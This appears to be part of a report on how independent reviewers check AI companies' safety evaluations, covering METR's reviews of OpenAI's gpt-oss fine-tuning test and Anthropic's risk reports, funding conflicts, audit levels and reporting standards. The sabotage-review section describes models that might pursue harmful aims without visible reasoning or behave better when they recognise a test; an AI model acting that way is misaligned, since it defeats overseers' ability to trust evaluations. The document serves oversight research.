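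Some critics doubt that METR was independent to begin with. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that professional rules would disqualify an accountant with comparable ties. Anthropic's criteria are narrower and don't cover friendships or shared offices. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and notes that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

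The objection about social ties has some force, but METR's record suggests that they don't decide its conclusions. In its review of Anthropic's February report, for example, METR found that the company had not adequately supported its main claim. The objection about power is harder to answer. METR can't stop a release or demand a document, and a group that expects to need access again has a reason to phrase its criticism gently. A contract that guarantees access for several years, whatever the evaluators publish, would weaken that incentive. So would requiring the company to explain publicly why it ended an arrangement early.

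### Paying the reviewer

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. This rules out the most direct form of financial pressure, but assessors may still hope for another contract. A firm that earns a third of its income from one AI company knows that a harsh report would be bad for business, even if nobody pressures it.

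Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture shows how complicated the commercial relationship between a developer and its reviewer can become. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the companies say each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards from inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture helps other businesses adopt AI, so a damaging report about Claude could hurt its own sales.

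Accenture may well have the technical skill, and Anthropic has been open about the weakness of the arrangement, saying that money from a shared pool or from government would be better but that neither source exists yet. That is a fair reason to begin with direct payment, but it doesn't make Accenture financially independent. A favourable report from Accenture therefore deserves less weight than the same report from an organisation with nothing to sell to Anthropic or its customers.

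Firms that make tests can have a similar conflict. Scale AI, which helped create Humanity's Last Exam and built SWE-Bench Pro, also sells training data to AI developers. Such a company can profit from a difficult test by selling data that helps models pass it. This matters even if the company does nothing dishonest, because it will naturally choose to test skills it knows how to teach. In 2025 Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale.

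Ownership of the test can also be a problem. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to produce most of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to much of the material. Epoch did not disclose this until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a striking score on the test. Epoch later acknowledged that it should have been more open, including with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. The score may have been genuine, but readers didn't know about the arrangement and so could not take it into account. Whoever publishes a test should therefore name its funders and say who has seen the answers.

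### Pooled funding and audits

In a pooled system, companies would pay into a common fund, and a separate body would choose the evaluator and set the fee. A company could not reward a lenient evaluator with more work or punish a strict one by hiring a different one.

Good evidence for this idea comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. These auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed the system for a random group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of the readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories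 reduced their pollution.

The experiment shows that the old payment system was corrupting the results. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the pool, because the researchers changed several things at once, and the random rechecks may have been just as important. Rechecks are easier to arrange for chimney smoke than for a judgement about whether a model is dangerous. For AI, the closest equivalent would be to send the same transcripts to another evaluator without warning. Random assignment also needs enough qualified evaluators, and few organisations can test the most advanced models.

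In *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors use secure access to non-public information to verify companies' claims about safety and security. They define four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. These labels would be clearer than "independently reviewed", which can describe anything from a week spent reading a document to a year working inside the company. They would be most useful if auditors also disclosed who paid for each audit, since an auditor with excellent access may still have an incentive to please a client who could hire them again.

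### What rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further than most rules in requiring outside evaluation. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, and Appendix 3 of that chapter covers how signatories should evaluate them. Internal teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk being evaluated. Signatories must also have qualified independent outsiders evaluate the model. To qualify, outsiders need expertise in the subject, experience in testing models and adequate information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets.

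The Code lets a signatory skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but a company could too easily qualify for it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

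California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires less. Large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in their assessments, but they don't have to use any. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency. Evaluators can cite it when a company offers poor terms, but the company can still choose a less demanding evaluator.

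Companies have begun to ask for stronger rules. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation that would include both auditing and evaluators inside AI companies. A law could give evaluators access that the company can't withdraw, which no voluntary agreement has provided. It could also apply to companies that have made no promises.

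### Matching independence to the decision

More independence usually costs more money and time, so a team needs some way to decide how much to buy. A rough calculation can help. Let *p* be the chance that the current interpretation contains a serious mistake, *r* the chance that a reviewer will find it and get it corrected, and *L* the loss if nobody does. The review is worth its cost *C* if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

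Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company is wrong about its protocol checker, and that a mistake would cost one laboratory $50,000 in ruined experiments. A colleague who would correct 30% of such mistakes saves an average of $1,500, so a review that costs $1,000 is worthwhile. An outside laboratory might correct 70% of them for $15,000. Its review would save an average of $2,000 more than the colleague's but cost $14,000 more. But if 100 laboratories will rely on the claim, the loss rises to $5 million and the outside review adds $200,000 in expected savings.

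The value of *r* depends on the reviewer's influence as well as skill. If an outside reviewer finds 90% of serious mistakes but the company ignores the reviewer half the time, only 45% are corrected, fewer than with an internal team that finds 60% and always gets its way. A company that wants to benefit from an outside review should therefore agree in advance to answer each objection before it makes its decision.

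The calculation does not work for catastrophic risks, because nobody can estimate the chances well and most of the loss would fall on people outside the company. A company that counted only its own losses would choose a reviewer who was not independent enough, even if it calculated correctly. For such decisions, someone who represents the people at risk should choose the reviewer.

| Decision that depends on the result | Reasonable minimum |
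|---|---|
| Which of two prompts to use during development | A colleague who reads a sample of answers without knowing which prompt produced them |
| Whether to advertise a score | A separate internal team, with the transcripts published or an outsider checking a sample |
| Whether a customer should replace staff or skip safety checks | A reviewer whom the customer chooses and pays |
| Whether to release a model that might help someone cause mass deaths | An outside group or government institute that can test the model without its safeguards, finishes before the decision and can publish its conclusion |

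A team that can't afford the right level of independence for the whole evaluation can pay for it in the part where the company's interests could most affect the result. In the protocol test, the company's staff could run the model and save all 300 answers. An outside technician would judge only the doubtful ones, without knowing the passing score. If the laboratory manager paid the technician, neither the company's sales team nor its evaluation team could influence the verdict by promising more work.

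## What outside reviews of company evaluations have found

Few outside reviews of AI evaluations have left a detailed public record. In one that did, OpenAI asked outsiders in 2025 to criticise the design of a safety test before running it on the model it planned to release. In another, METR examined in 2026 how Anthropic had interpreted evidence the company had already collected.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

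OpenAI's gpt-oss models are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but not one that people have downloaded. Someone could also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests or to improve its dangerous skills. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried this before the release. The company retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, then tested whether the result reached its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

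OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers read an early draft of the paper and details of the training data, and questioned the researchers for an hour. The preliminary results came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss after receiving the recommendations, so the reviewers could still influence those experiments. SecureBio was not a fully detached reviewer, because it had also supplied some of the tests and later ran others on the retrained model.

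The scope was narrow. OpenAI wanted recommendations for better elicitation or additional tests that were relevant to catastrophic risk and that it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. That deadline would have ruled out, for example, a trial in which beginners attempt laboratory work with the model's help. METR didn't assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. It also didn't consider what would happen if someone with more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined, such as a biology start-up, retrained the model extensively and published the result.

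Within these limits, METR made 17 recommendations. Seven were about elicitation, six were about additional tests, one was about safeguards, and three were requests for information. METR marked six of the 17 as urgent.

| METR's urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory troubleshooting, is reliable | Corrected the test and reran all the models |
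| Train the model on material more like ProtocolQA | Added practice in finding errors in protocols |
| Show how scores change when the model gets more computing power per question | Published this for some of its tests |
| State what money, skills and data the imagined attacker has | Described them in the paper |
| Separate refusals from real failures | Published results for a version trained not to refuse |
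| Publish clear criteria for "High" and justify using ProtocolQA | Explained what ProtocolQA adds, but published no criteria |

METR counted the first five as implemented and the last as partly addressed. It reported that OpenAI said it had adopted 9 of the 17 recommendations, although METR's table adds up to 8, or 9 if the partly addressed one is included.

OpenAI reported that it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all reviewers combined, including 9 of the 12 marked urgent. These figures are hard to reconcile with METR's. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and marked six as urgent, the other reviewers made only five, so at most 11 could have been urgent, rather than 12. The reviewers may have made some of the same recommendations but disagreed about their urgency. The number of recommendations adopted is a poor measure of a review, because correcting one decisive test can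 matter more than making ten edits to the paper.

### Why ProtocolQA mattered

In OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA, a model reads a laboratory protocol that contains an error, learns how the experiment turned out and must say how to fix the procedure. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 model beat the expert baseline in all of the company's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. OpenAI classified o3 as close to "High" but below it. A fault in ProtocolQA could therefore affect whether OpenAI classified a later model as "High".

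An earlier version of the test had a fault that made models look better than they were. METR lists the correction under its own recommendation but doesn't say who found the problem or what it was. OpenAI said it reran o3 with a blocklist of websites the model couldn't open. Wallace and colleagues list a site where scientists publish protocols among the blocked sources. Models had probably been able to find the original protocol and compare it with the altered one, which takes much less understanding of laboratory work than troubleshooting does.

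The correction lowered the scores, which made the models look less dangerous. METR's request for more relevant training, by contrast, gave the model a better chance of scoring well. The model still scored below the expert baseline after that training, which makes its low score more convincing.

OpenAI also responded to the reviewers by adding a troubleshooting test that models could not have seen before. Scientists wrote out protocols they had used that were not available online, then invented realistic mistakes. They submitted more than 100 protocols, and OpenAI kept 52 after a quality check. Every model scored below the threshold of 36.4%, which was the 80th percentile of scores from only 12 experts. With so few people, that percentile is close to the third-best score, so another dozen experts could easily have produced a different threshold.

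OpenAI said it had clarified how it calculated the baselines, but its two publications still describe the same 54% figure for ProtocolQA differently. In the model card it is the score of the experts' consensus answers, and in the paper it is the 80th-percentile expert's score. The two scores could be equal, but readers can't tell which one OpenAI meant to use as the standard.

One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from OpenAI's risk criteria because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI rejected it, replying that no other test gave the same information and that wider changes to its criteria were out of scope. Dropping ProtocolQA would have left three tests, and o3 had already beaten the experts on all of them, so the choice could have affected the classification of several models. Whether OpenAI was right depends on whether an attacker needs the skill that ProtocolQA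 measures. If not, the low score on that test should not have outweighed the other three results.

### Thresholds that OpenAI did not publish

METR asked how OpenAI decides that a model is "High", including which expert baselines the model would have to exceed. OpenAI answered that it uses "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. METR raised the question again after reading the published paper. This time OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them.

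These answers are compatible, because a company can set thresholds for individual tests in advance and then weigh the results together with other evidence, as OpenAI's risk policy allows. But outsiders can't check either step. If the retrained model had beaten the experts on ProtocolQA, OpenAI might have classified it as "High" or decided that other evidence mattered more.

OpenAI's published argument relies partly on a comparison with o3, which it had already judged to be below "High". In OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the rest. This is good evidence that gpt-oss was no more capable than o3 in the tested skills. But it doesn't show that o3 was classified correctly, and OpenAI presumably made that classification with the same kind of unpublished criteria.

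METR would prefer a company to publish its thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. It accepts that this is difficult when the company adds new tests, and suggests the company could instead share updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests.

The published review also leaves out some evidence on this dispute. OpenAI, which had the right to approve METR's text, asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the paper's early draft and its final version. METR removed the reference, which was part of its discussion of the recommendation about criteria, and said its conclusions had not changed. The comparison might have shown readers whether OpenAI's explanation of its criteria became clearer or vaguer after the review.

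### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic considered the danger that AI could automate research and development. Very rapid progress could upset the balance of power between countries, or give a model with harmful goals the means to do great damage. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low" because Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was far from being able to fully automate such work. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields.

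Anthropic's automated tests could no longer rule out that the model had the skills of an entry-level researcher. The model had reached or nearly reached the highest possible score on most tasks in one internal set. On another set it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 threshold below which Anthropic would have ruled out those skills, though this didn't prove that the model had them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company then relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of its employees.

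Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 had a better than even chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and scaffolding. It wrote in the Risk Report that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". Staff said the model couldn't manage an ambiguous week-long task and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

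The word "none" was wrong. Five of the 16 participants had at first chosen an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. However, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic believed this person had been "clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that an accurate summary would say that one participant didn't answer directly and the other 15, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

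One answer in 16 doesn't change the majority view. But the person whose answer was missing had suggested a higher risk in their first response, so Anthropic had less reason than usual to assume the answer would have been "no".

The follow-up could have biased the result, since Anthropic contacted only the five employees whose answers implied more risk. Anyone who had chosen "unlikely" by mistake kept that answer. METR considered this a minor problem and saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, though it had read only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic could have avoided the bias by contacting all 16.

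METR was more concerned about the answer options, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 49%, so even a unanimous "unlikely" would only weakly support a claim that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write any percentage.

METR also found the survey's wording slightly leading and thought it might encourage staff to understate what the model could do. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards, and an introductory sentence told staff that their answers would be a main input in deciding whether the model had reached it. The heading above the key question referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

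METR rated the small sample as another minor issue. Even if the 16 employees were a random sample and all had immediately answered "unlikely", as many as 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed (0.83^16 is about 5%). But a larger survey with the same answer choices would have had the same main weakness.

A larger sample also wouldn't correct a mistake that most employees share. METR's earlier experiments had made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work. In its 2025 trial with experienced programmers, participants believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. METR was especially sceptical about asking staff to estimate the improvement that better tools could bring to a model they had used only briefly.

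### A correct conclusion without enough evidence

METR found two gaps between the survey and Anthropic's conclusion. First, a model that can't fully automate research might still speed it up dramatically. For example, it could do all the programming, experiments and analysis while people only choose the direction. Second, Anthropic gave no detailed argument that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in other fields. METR thought this claim was probably true but wanted evidence for it.

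METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field persuaded it to agree.

That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, because many users had a strong incentive to automate research, and some of them would probably have noticed within a few months if the model could do it. But nobody had that evidence when Anthropic released the model in February, so METR's agreement in May doesn't show that Anthropic had good enough grounds for its conclusion at the time. This matters for later models because a company that repeats the same kind of survey may eventually get a reassuring answer about a dangerous model.

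METR began the formal review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and shared its final text on 27 April. It wrote one version about the original report and another that anticipated two corrections. METR expected Anthropic to make clear that one employee had never directly answered, and to add that the survey had asked only about "modest" improvements to the model's scaffolding. Without the word "modest", the staff seemed to have ruled out more than they had. The corrections would make the description accurate but leave the evidence as weak as before, and METR's overall verdict was the same in both versions. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it removed nothing from the text.

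Outsiders could see some of the problems without special access. In February, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, pointed out that only 11 of the 16 employees had initially given a clear answer, and warned of groupthink and social pressure. METR could add the missing answer and the exact wording because Anthropic had given it private information about the survey.

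By July 2026 Anthropic was using a threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" in its assessment of Claude Opus 5. This fits METR's objection that acceleration can be dangerous before automation is complete. The review may not have caused the change, though, because Anthropic had already mentioned dramatic acceleration in the industry-wide recommendations it cited in February.

### METR's reviews of sabotage risk

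METR also reviewed two Anthropic reports on sabotage. Sabotage here means a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. METR agreed with the overall conclusion both times but thought parts of the argument were weak.

| Report | Where METR agreed | METR's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, reviewed in October 2025 | The risk of catastrophic sabotage was low | The model could act on harmful aims without spelling out its reasoning, and the tests might miss this |
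| Report on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed in March 2026 | The risk was very low but not negligible | The model might behave better when it recognises a test, which would make the tests less sensitive |

In the pilot report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that Anthropic had not made clear which tasks it meant, and that a model might need very little reasoning to notice a test or pursue a harmful aim. This made METR slightly less confident in the conclusion, but it still considered such hidden behaviour unlikely, partly because of the model's limited abilities. It recommended more tests and better tracking of incidents.

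For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had more direct evidence of a gap. It noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, so it suspected that similar problems remained undiscovered. As with the review of automated research, METR was more confident because the public had already been using the model, in this case for several weeks without a major incident.

METR (2025) had access to a draft of the internal review while it worked on the pilot report. Bowman and colleagues later released that review alongside METR's. Seeing the draft may have helped METR find weak points faster, but it also makes any agreement between the two teams weaker evidence than if they had formed their opinions separately.

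Anthropic revised the pilot report several times while METR was reviewing it. Some of the review's most useful effects may therefore be corrections that readers of the final report can't see. For the same reason, the objections listed in the published review may make the original draft look better than it was.

### How often reviews catch errors

These cases show that outside reviewers can catch important errors, but they don't show how many errors reviewers miss. METR found a miscounted answer in one section of Anthropic's February report, but a more serious problem was in a section METR had not reviewed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic had failed to consider the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models. In August Anthropic raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low"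 to "low". A careful review of the whole report might have found this omission, but reviewers who relied on Anthropic's own list of possible dangers could easily have missed it too.

It is also hard to tell how much the reviews affected the companies' conclusions. OpenAI corrected ProtocolQA but didn't publish a comparison of the old and new scores that would show whether the fault could have changed a model's classification. Neither company publicly reversed its main conclusion in response to these reviews. Perhaps the conclusions were right from the start, the reviewers were too cautious in their criticism, or the companies fixed the most serious problems in private.

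METR took part in all four reviews, so they show more about METR's strengths and weaknesses than about outside review in general. METR knows a great deal about testing AI models, but said it lacked the expertise in areas such as biology and cybersecurity to investigate whether AI research is a good early indicator for them. The companies that invited these reviews may also be more careful than companies that refuse them. The reviewers had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, so their record with a cooperative company doesn't show how they would do with one that tried to mislead them.

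If two reviewers check the same evaluation separately, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds 10 errors and the other finds 8, including 4 that the first also found. The second reviewer found 40% of the errors that the first did. If the second reviewer also found 40% of all the errors, the evaluation contains about 8/0.4 = 20. Together they found 14, so about 6 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers will tend to find the errors that are easier to spot.

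Another way is to plant errors. In a 2008 study, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent papers with deliberate mistakes to reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first paper they read. Reviewers of AI evaluations may do much better, since they often have weeks to work and can question the people who ran the tests. An AI company could test this by giving two teams, working separately, the same evaluation with several planted errors and publishing what each team found.

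## Reporting disagreements and recognising a nominal review

METR and OpenAI counted the adopted recommendations for gpt-oss slightly differently, but METR had published a table of them, so readers could check the count themselves. Without a record like that, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers had no objections or the designer ignored the objections they raised.

### Keeping a log

A log needs one dated entry per recommendation, with its urgency, the designer's response and the reason for that response. Urgency is clearer when the entry names what has to wait until the designer has dealt with the point, such as the evaluation run or the announcement of its results, than when it is labelled "high" or "low". The reviewer should record whether each point has been resolved, because a designer may count a partial fix as a complete one.

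This short log covers the invented protocol test. Technicians who reviewed the design made the first three recommendations, and the independent interpreter made the last two.

| Recommendation | Settle before | Response | Designer's reason | Reviewer's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the comparison with a trained technician | The run | Accepted | No technician has taken the test | Settled |
| Add errors that show only when a reader compares two steps | The run | Partly accepted: 20 of the 150 planted errors | The technicians had time to write and check only 20 | Settled if the team reports those 20 separately |
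| Let the model search the web, as technicians do | The run | Rejected | The model could find the original protocol and compare the two texts. It will get suppliers' data sheets instead | Settled |
| Restore the missing full stops and run the test again | The announcement | Accepted | They may give away the altered steps | Settled |
| Say that the result may not apply to mistakes people make by accident | The announcement | Rejected | The team thinks planted errors are a fair substitute | Still disagrees |

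The technicians' point about web search was reasonable, since they look things up at work, but the same access probably inflated scores on the early version of ProtocolQA. The team explained this risk and offered the data sheets, which address most of the technicians' concern. A log in which the designer accepts every request is less reassuring than it looks, because reviewers sometimes ask for the wrong thing and a company could list only the requests it was happy to grant.

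### Publishing a dissent

If a dispute is still open when the results come out, the reviewer should be able to publish a dissent beside the designer's conclusion. The dissent can be short, but it should state which claim the reviewer disputes, on what evidence, and what result would change the reviewer's mind.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks companies to describe notable disagreements over the results and how they handled them. A company that had none should say so and explain how it would have handled one. In the standard's invented example, three of the eight people on a safety team dissent. One wants a higher risk rating, another wants four to six more weeks of testing, and the third wants the company to plan for the model crossing the next threshold within three months. Three outside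 experts vote two to one for the original rating. The chief executive and the chief safety officer then keep the rating but decide to retest the model sooner and monitor its use more closely.

Readers learn far more from an account like this than from "experts reviewed our assessment". But the company is still summarising its own critics, and it can easily make an objection sound weaker than it was. A statement in the dissenter's own words is better, provided the company has no right to block it.

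### Agreeing on a test both sides will accept

Disputes about facts that nobody has measured yet suit an adversarial collaboration, in which the two opponents run a joint study, often with a neutral moderator. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) points out that scientists otherwise rarely have to resolve contradictory claims, so each side can go on publishing studies that support its own view.

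An early example comes from research on goals at work. According to SIOP's *It was science at its best*, Gary Latham had argued that letting people help set their goals made little difference to their commitment or performance, and Miriam Erez had argued the opposite. In 1988 they published a series of experiments they had designed together, with Edwin Locke as the neutral party. Much of the difference came from how they had assigned goals to people who had no say in them: Latham's experimenters had explained the reasons for a goal, while Erez's had only announced it.

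According to doc.surf's *Adversarial collaboration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman developed a similar method about ten years later without knowing of their work, and may have coined the name. He had modest hopes of persuading anyone. "People don't change their minds," he said in his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*.

One of Kahneman's own disputes shows what the method can achieve. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' happiness rose with income but levelled off at around $75,000 a year. They had used more than 450,000 answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had felt happy during much of the previous day. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that average happiness kept rising well beyond $200,000. He had asked 33,391 employed adults to rate their feelings on a continuous scale, usually three times a day.

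*Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) describes how Killingsworth and Kahneman resolved the conflict, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. They first agreed that both findings were sound and that Killingsworth's scale was more sensitive. They therefore expected the plateau to appear somewhere in his data, and predicted it would be among the unhappiest people. After adjusting for inflation, they compared incomes below and above $100,000.

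They found the plateau where they had predicted. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope against the logarithm of income fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to 0.34 above it, and the second slope was not significantly different from zero. In the middle of the range, happiness kept rising above $100,000. Among the happiest people, it rose faster above $100,000 than below it, which neither side had expected.

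The cause was a failure of construct validity, because Kahneman and Deaton had treated a measure of unhappiness as a measure of happiness. In the 2010 survey, people with high incomes averaged 89% of the maximum score for positive feelings, so the questions could not separate the fairly happy from the very happy. Killingsworth and colleagues compare this to a test that nearly all healthy elderly people pass, which can measure dementia but not intelligence. Killingsworth had made a different mistake by looking only at averages, which hid the plateau.

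Opponents who reach agreement can still share an assumption. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objects that the joint analysis took the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it from Killingsworth's data. The method also allowed happiness to jump at that income, which would not fit the joint paper's explanation. Deaton took no part, and the collaborators warn readers not to assume that he endorses the paper. They explained the conflict convincingly, but the exact threshold needs a separate test.

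The last entry in the protocol log would suit this treatment. The designer and the interpreter could collect protocols containing accidental errors and compare how often the model detects those with how often it detects planted ones. Suppose they agree that a gap under 10 percentage points supports the designer and a larger one supports the interpreter, and that the 95% interval for the gap must lie entirely on one side of 10 points. The table shows what each side would need, assuming the model finds about 80% of planted errors.

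| Errors of each kind | Gap that settles it for the designer | Gap that settles it for the interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | About 1 point or less | About 20 points or more |
| 600 | About 5 points or less | About 15 points or more |

With 150 errors of each kind, most plausible results would be inconclusive. Finding 600 accidental errors would take a long time, so the two sides should also agree on what happens after an unclear result. A sensible default is for the company to claim only that the model finds planted errors.

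### Deciding when they still differ

Before the run, the team should name someone other than the designer or the reviewer to decide what to do with the model. That person should read both positions and write down which one they acted on and why. For the protocol test, this is the laboratory manager. For a model that might help someone cause mass deaths, the executives who want to release it should not decide alone.

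The team should also decide what applies while the dispute lasts. This would normally be the narrower claim for a product and the stricter safeguards for a dangerous ability. Otherwise, the side that benefits from delay has no reason to settle.

A vote can work among equals, but it is a poor way to settle a dispute between one designer and one reviewer. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used votes to settle some of their disagreements when rating companies' safety reports. For most of the tests, two of them gave separate ratings, all three discussed the differences, and a majority vote settled the few that remained. They then sent each company their ratings and reasons, and considered its objections before publishing.

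### What reporting standards ask about reviewers

Companies' lists of what to disclose tend to include more about the test than about the people who check it. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, for example, lists the system tested, its tools, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results.

Three other proposals go further in different ways. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang and colleagues want every evaluation report to describe the circumstances of the evaluation, including who did it and on what terms. McCaslin and colleagues' standard has 28 detailed criteria for one kind of test. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026) gives a short list of minimum disclosures for all kinds of evaluators.

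| Subject | Staufer and colleagues | McCaslin and colleagues | Canadian AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Evaluators' expertise and background, without names if necessary | Qualifications and affiliations of graders and of whoever wrote the answer key | The evaluator's relationship with the developer |
| Access | Access to the model, time, computing power and funding | Model version, active safeguards, tools and settings | Model version and settings |
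| Conflicts of interest | How evaluators were selected and paid | The developer's role in any test it built with others | Any potential conflict |
| Disagreements | No separate heading | Notable disagreements and how the company handled them | Not among the minimum disclosures |
| Sensitive details | Evaluators may redact them | Companies may omit them if an independent party sees them and makes a statement | Evaluators may share more with governments and developers than with the public |

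To let readers judge a review, an evaluator could combine the first two, using Staufer and colleagues' questions about selection, pay and access and McCaslin and colleagues' question about disagreements. The Canadian list would be enough for a low-risk test, but a company could satisfy it without mentioning that its reviewers had objected.

### How much companies and evaluators disclose

Staufer and colleagues also scored 20 evaluation reports from October 2023 to February 2025, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a thorough account. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, but 0.35 for their access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which covers selection, pay and conflicts of interest. Only three reports gave any information on integrity, mostly about the people who had taken the tests for comparison.

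Outside evaluators did no better than companies on this point. All seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes scored zero for integrity. One expert whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed blamed a lack of time and a belief that technical details were enough to show quality. The scores don't mean that the evaluators had something to hide. Also, only eight of 21 laws, guidelines and company policies called for information on integrity, and only two called for information on access.

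Reed and colleagues applied McCaslin and colleagues' standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. They counted 23 criteria, treating alternatives such as human and automated grading as one. For 16 of these criteria, at least one company complied fully or in part. No company met the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

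Some of the omissions affected what readers could conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the rest. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, but it used an easier format than the test's makers later recommended. In the recommended format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

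These figures describe only three reports, which the companies published before the standard existed. All three raters had helped write the standard, so they were designers interpreting their own results. Separate ratings and the companies' right of reply reduce that problem but don't remove it. Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed.

### Signs of a nominal review

Good reporting does not guarantee a good review. McCaslin and colleagues say that a company could meet their whole standard with a badly flawed evaluation, as long as it disclosed enough for others to see the flaws. A review is nominal if nothing the reviewers found could have changed the conclusion. The following signs should make a reader suspicious, though each can have an innocent explanation.

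| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The review began after the team knew the results | The team hired the reviewers to interpret the results, and others had checked the design | The dates of the plan, the run and each review |
| The scope left out the main claim | The reviewers lacked the expertise, and someone else covered it | The written scope, and the name of whoever reviewed the main claim |
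| The reviewers saw no raw outputs | They reviewed only the design, or the outputs were dangerous | A statement from a trusted outsider who read a random sample |
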